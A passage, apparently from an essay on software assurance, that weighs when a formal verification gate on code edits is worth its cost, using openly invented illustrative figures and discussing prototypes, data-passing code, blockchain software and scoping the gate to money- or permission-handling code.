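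These numbers are invented. *SWE-Proof*'s rate of one wrong patch in four would be a poor choice for q because it includes faults that review would have caught, that would never have caused harm, or that a particular specification would not cover. A team can get a better estimate by listing last year's production faults and counting how many its planned specification would have ruled out. If the count is two in 500 edits, q is 0.4%. At $50,000 per fault, the gate would still save $95,000 a year after running costs, more than twice the cost of setting it up. The true value of q may be higher, since the list leaves out faults that nobody has discovered yet.

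By this estimate, a gate will usually not be worthwhile for a prototype that the team expects to throw away, a product whose requirements change every week, or an interface whose quality is mostly a matter of taste. A gate is also hard to justify for code that mainly passes data between outside services, because most of the likely faults are in the services. For such work, a pipeline like the one Storm and Shamim describe, with strict tests and careful review, is probably the better choice.

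Blockchain software is at the other extreme because, as category.xyz points out, nobody can reverse a payment on a blockchain and attackers have a strong financial reason to look for bugs. Many programs fall between these cases, with only a small part where a fault would do serious damage. A team can apply the formal gate to just the code that moves money or checks permissions. This takes less work to set up, but the team also needs to protect the boundary around that code, since an edit outside it could bypass the proved code.
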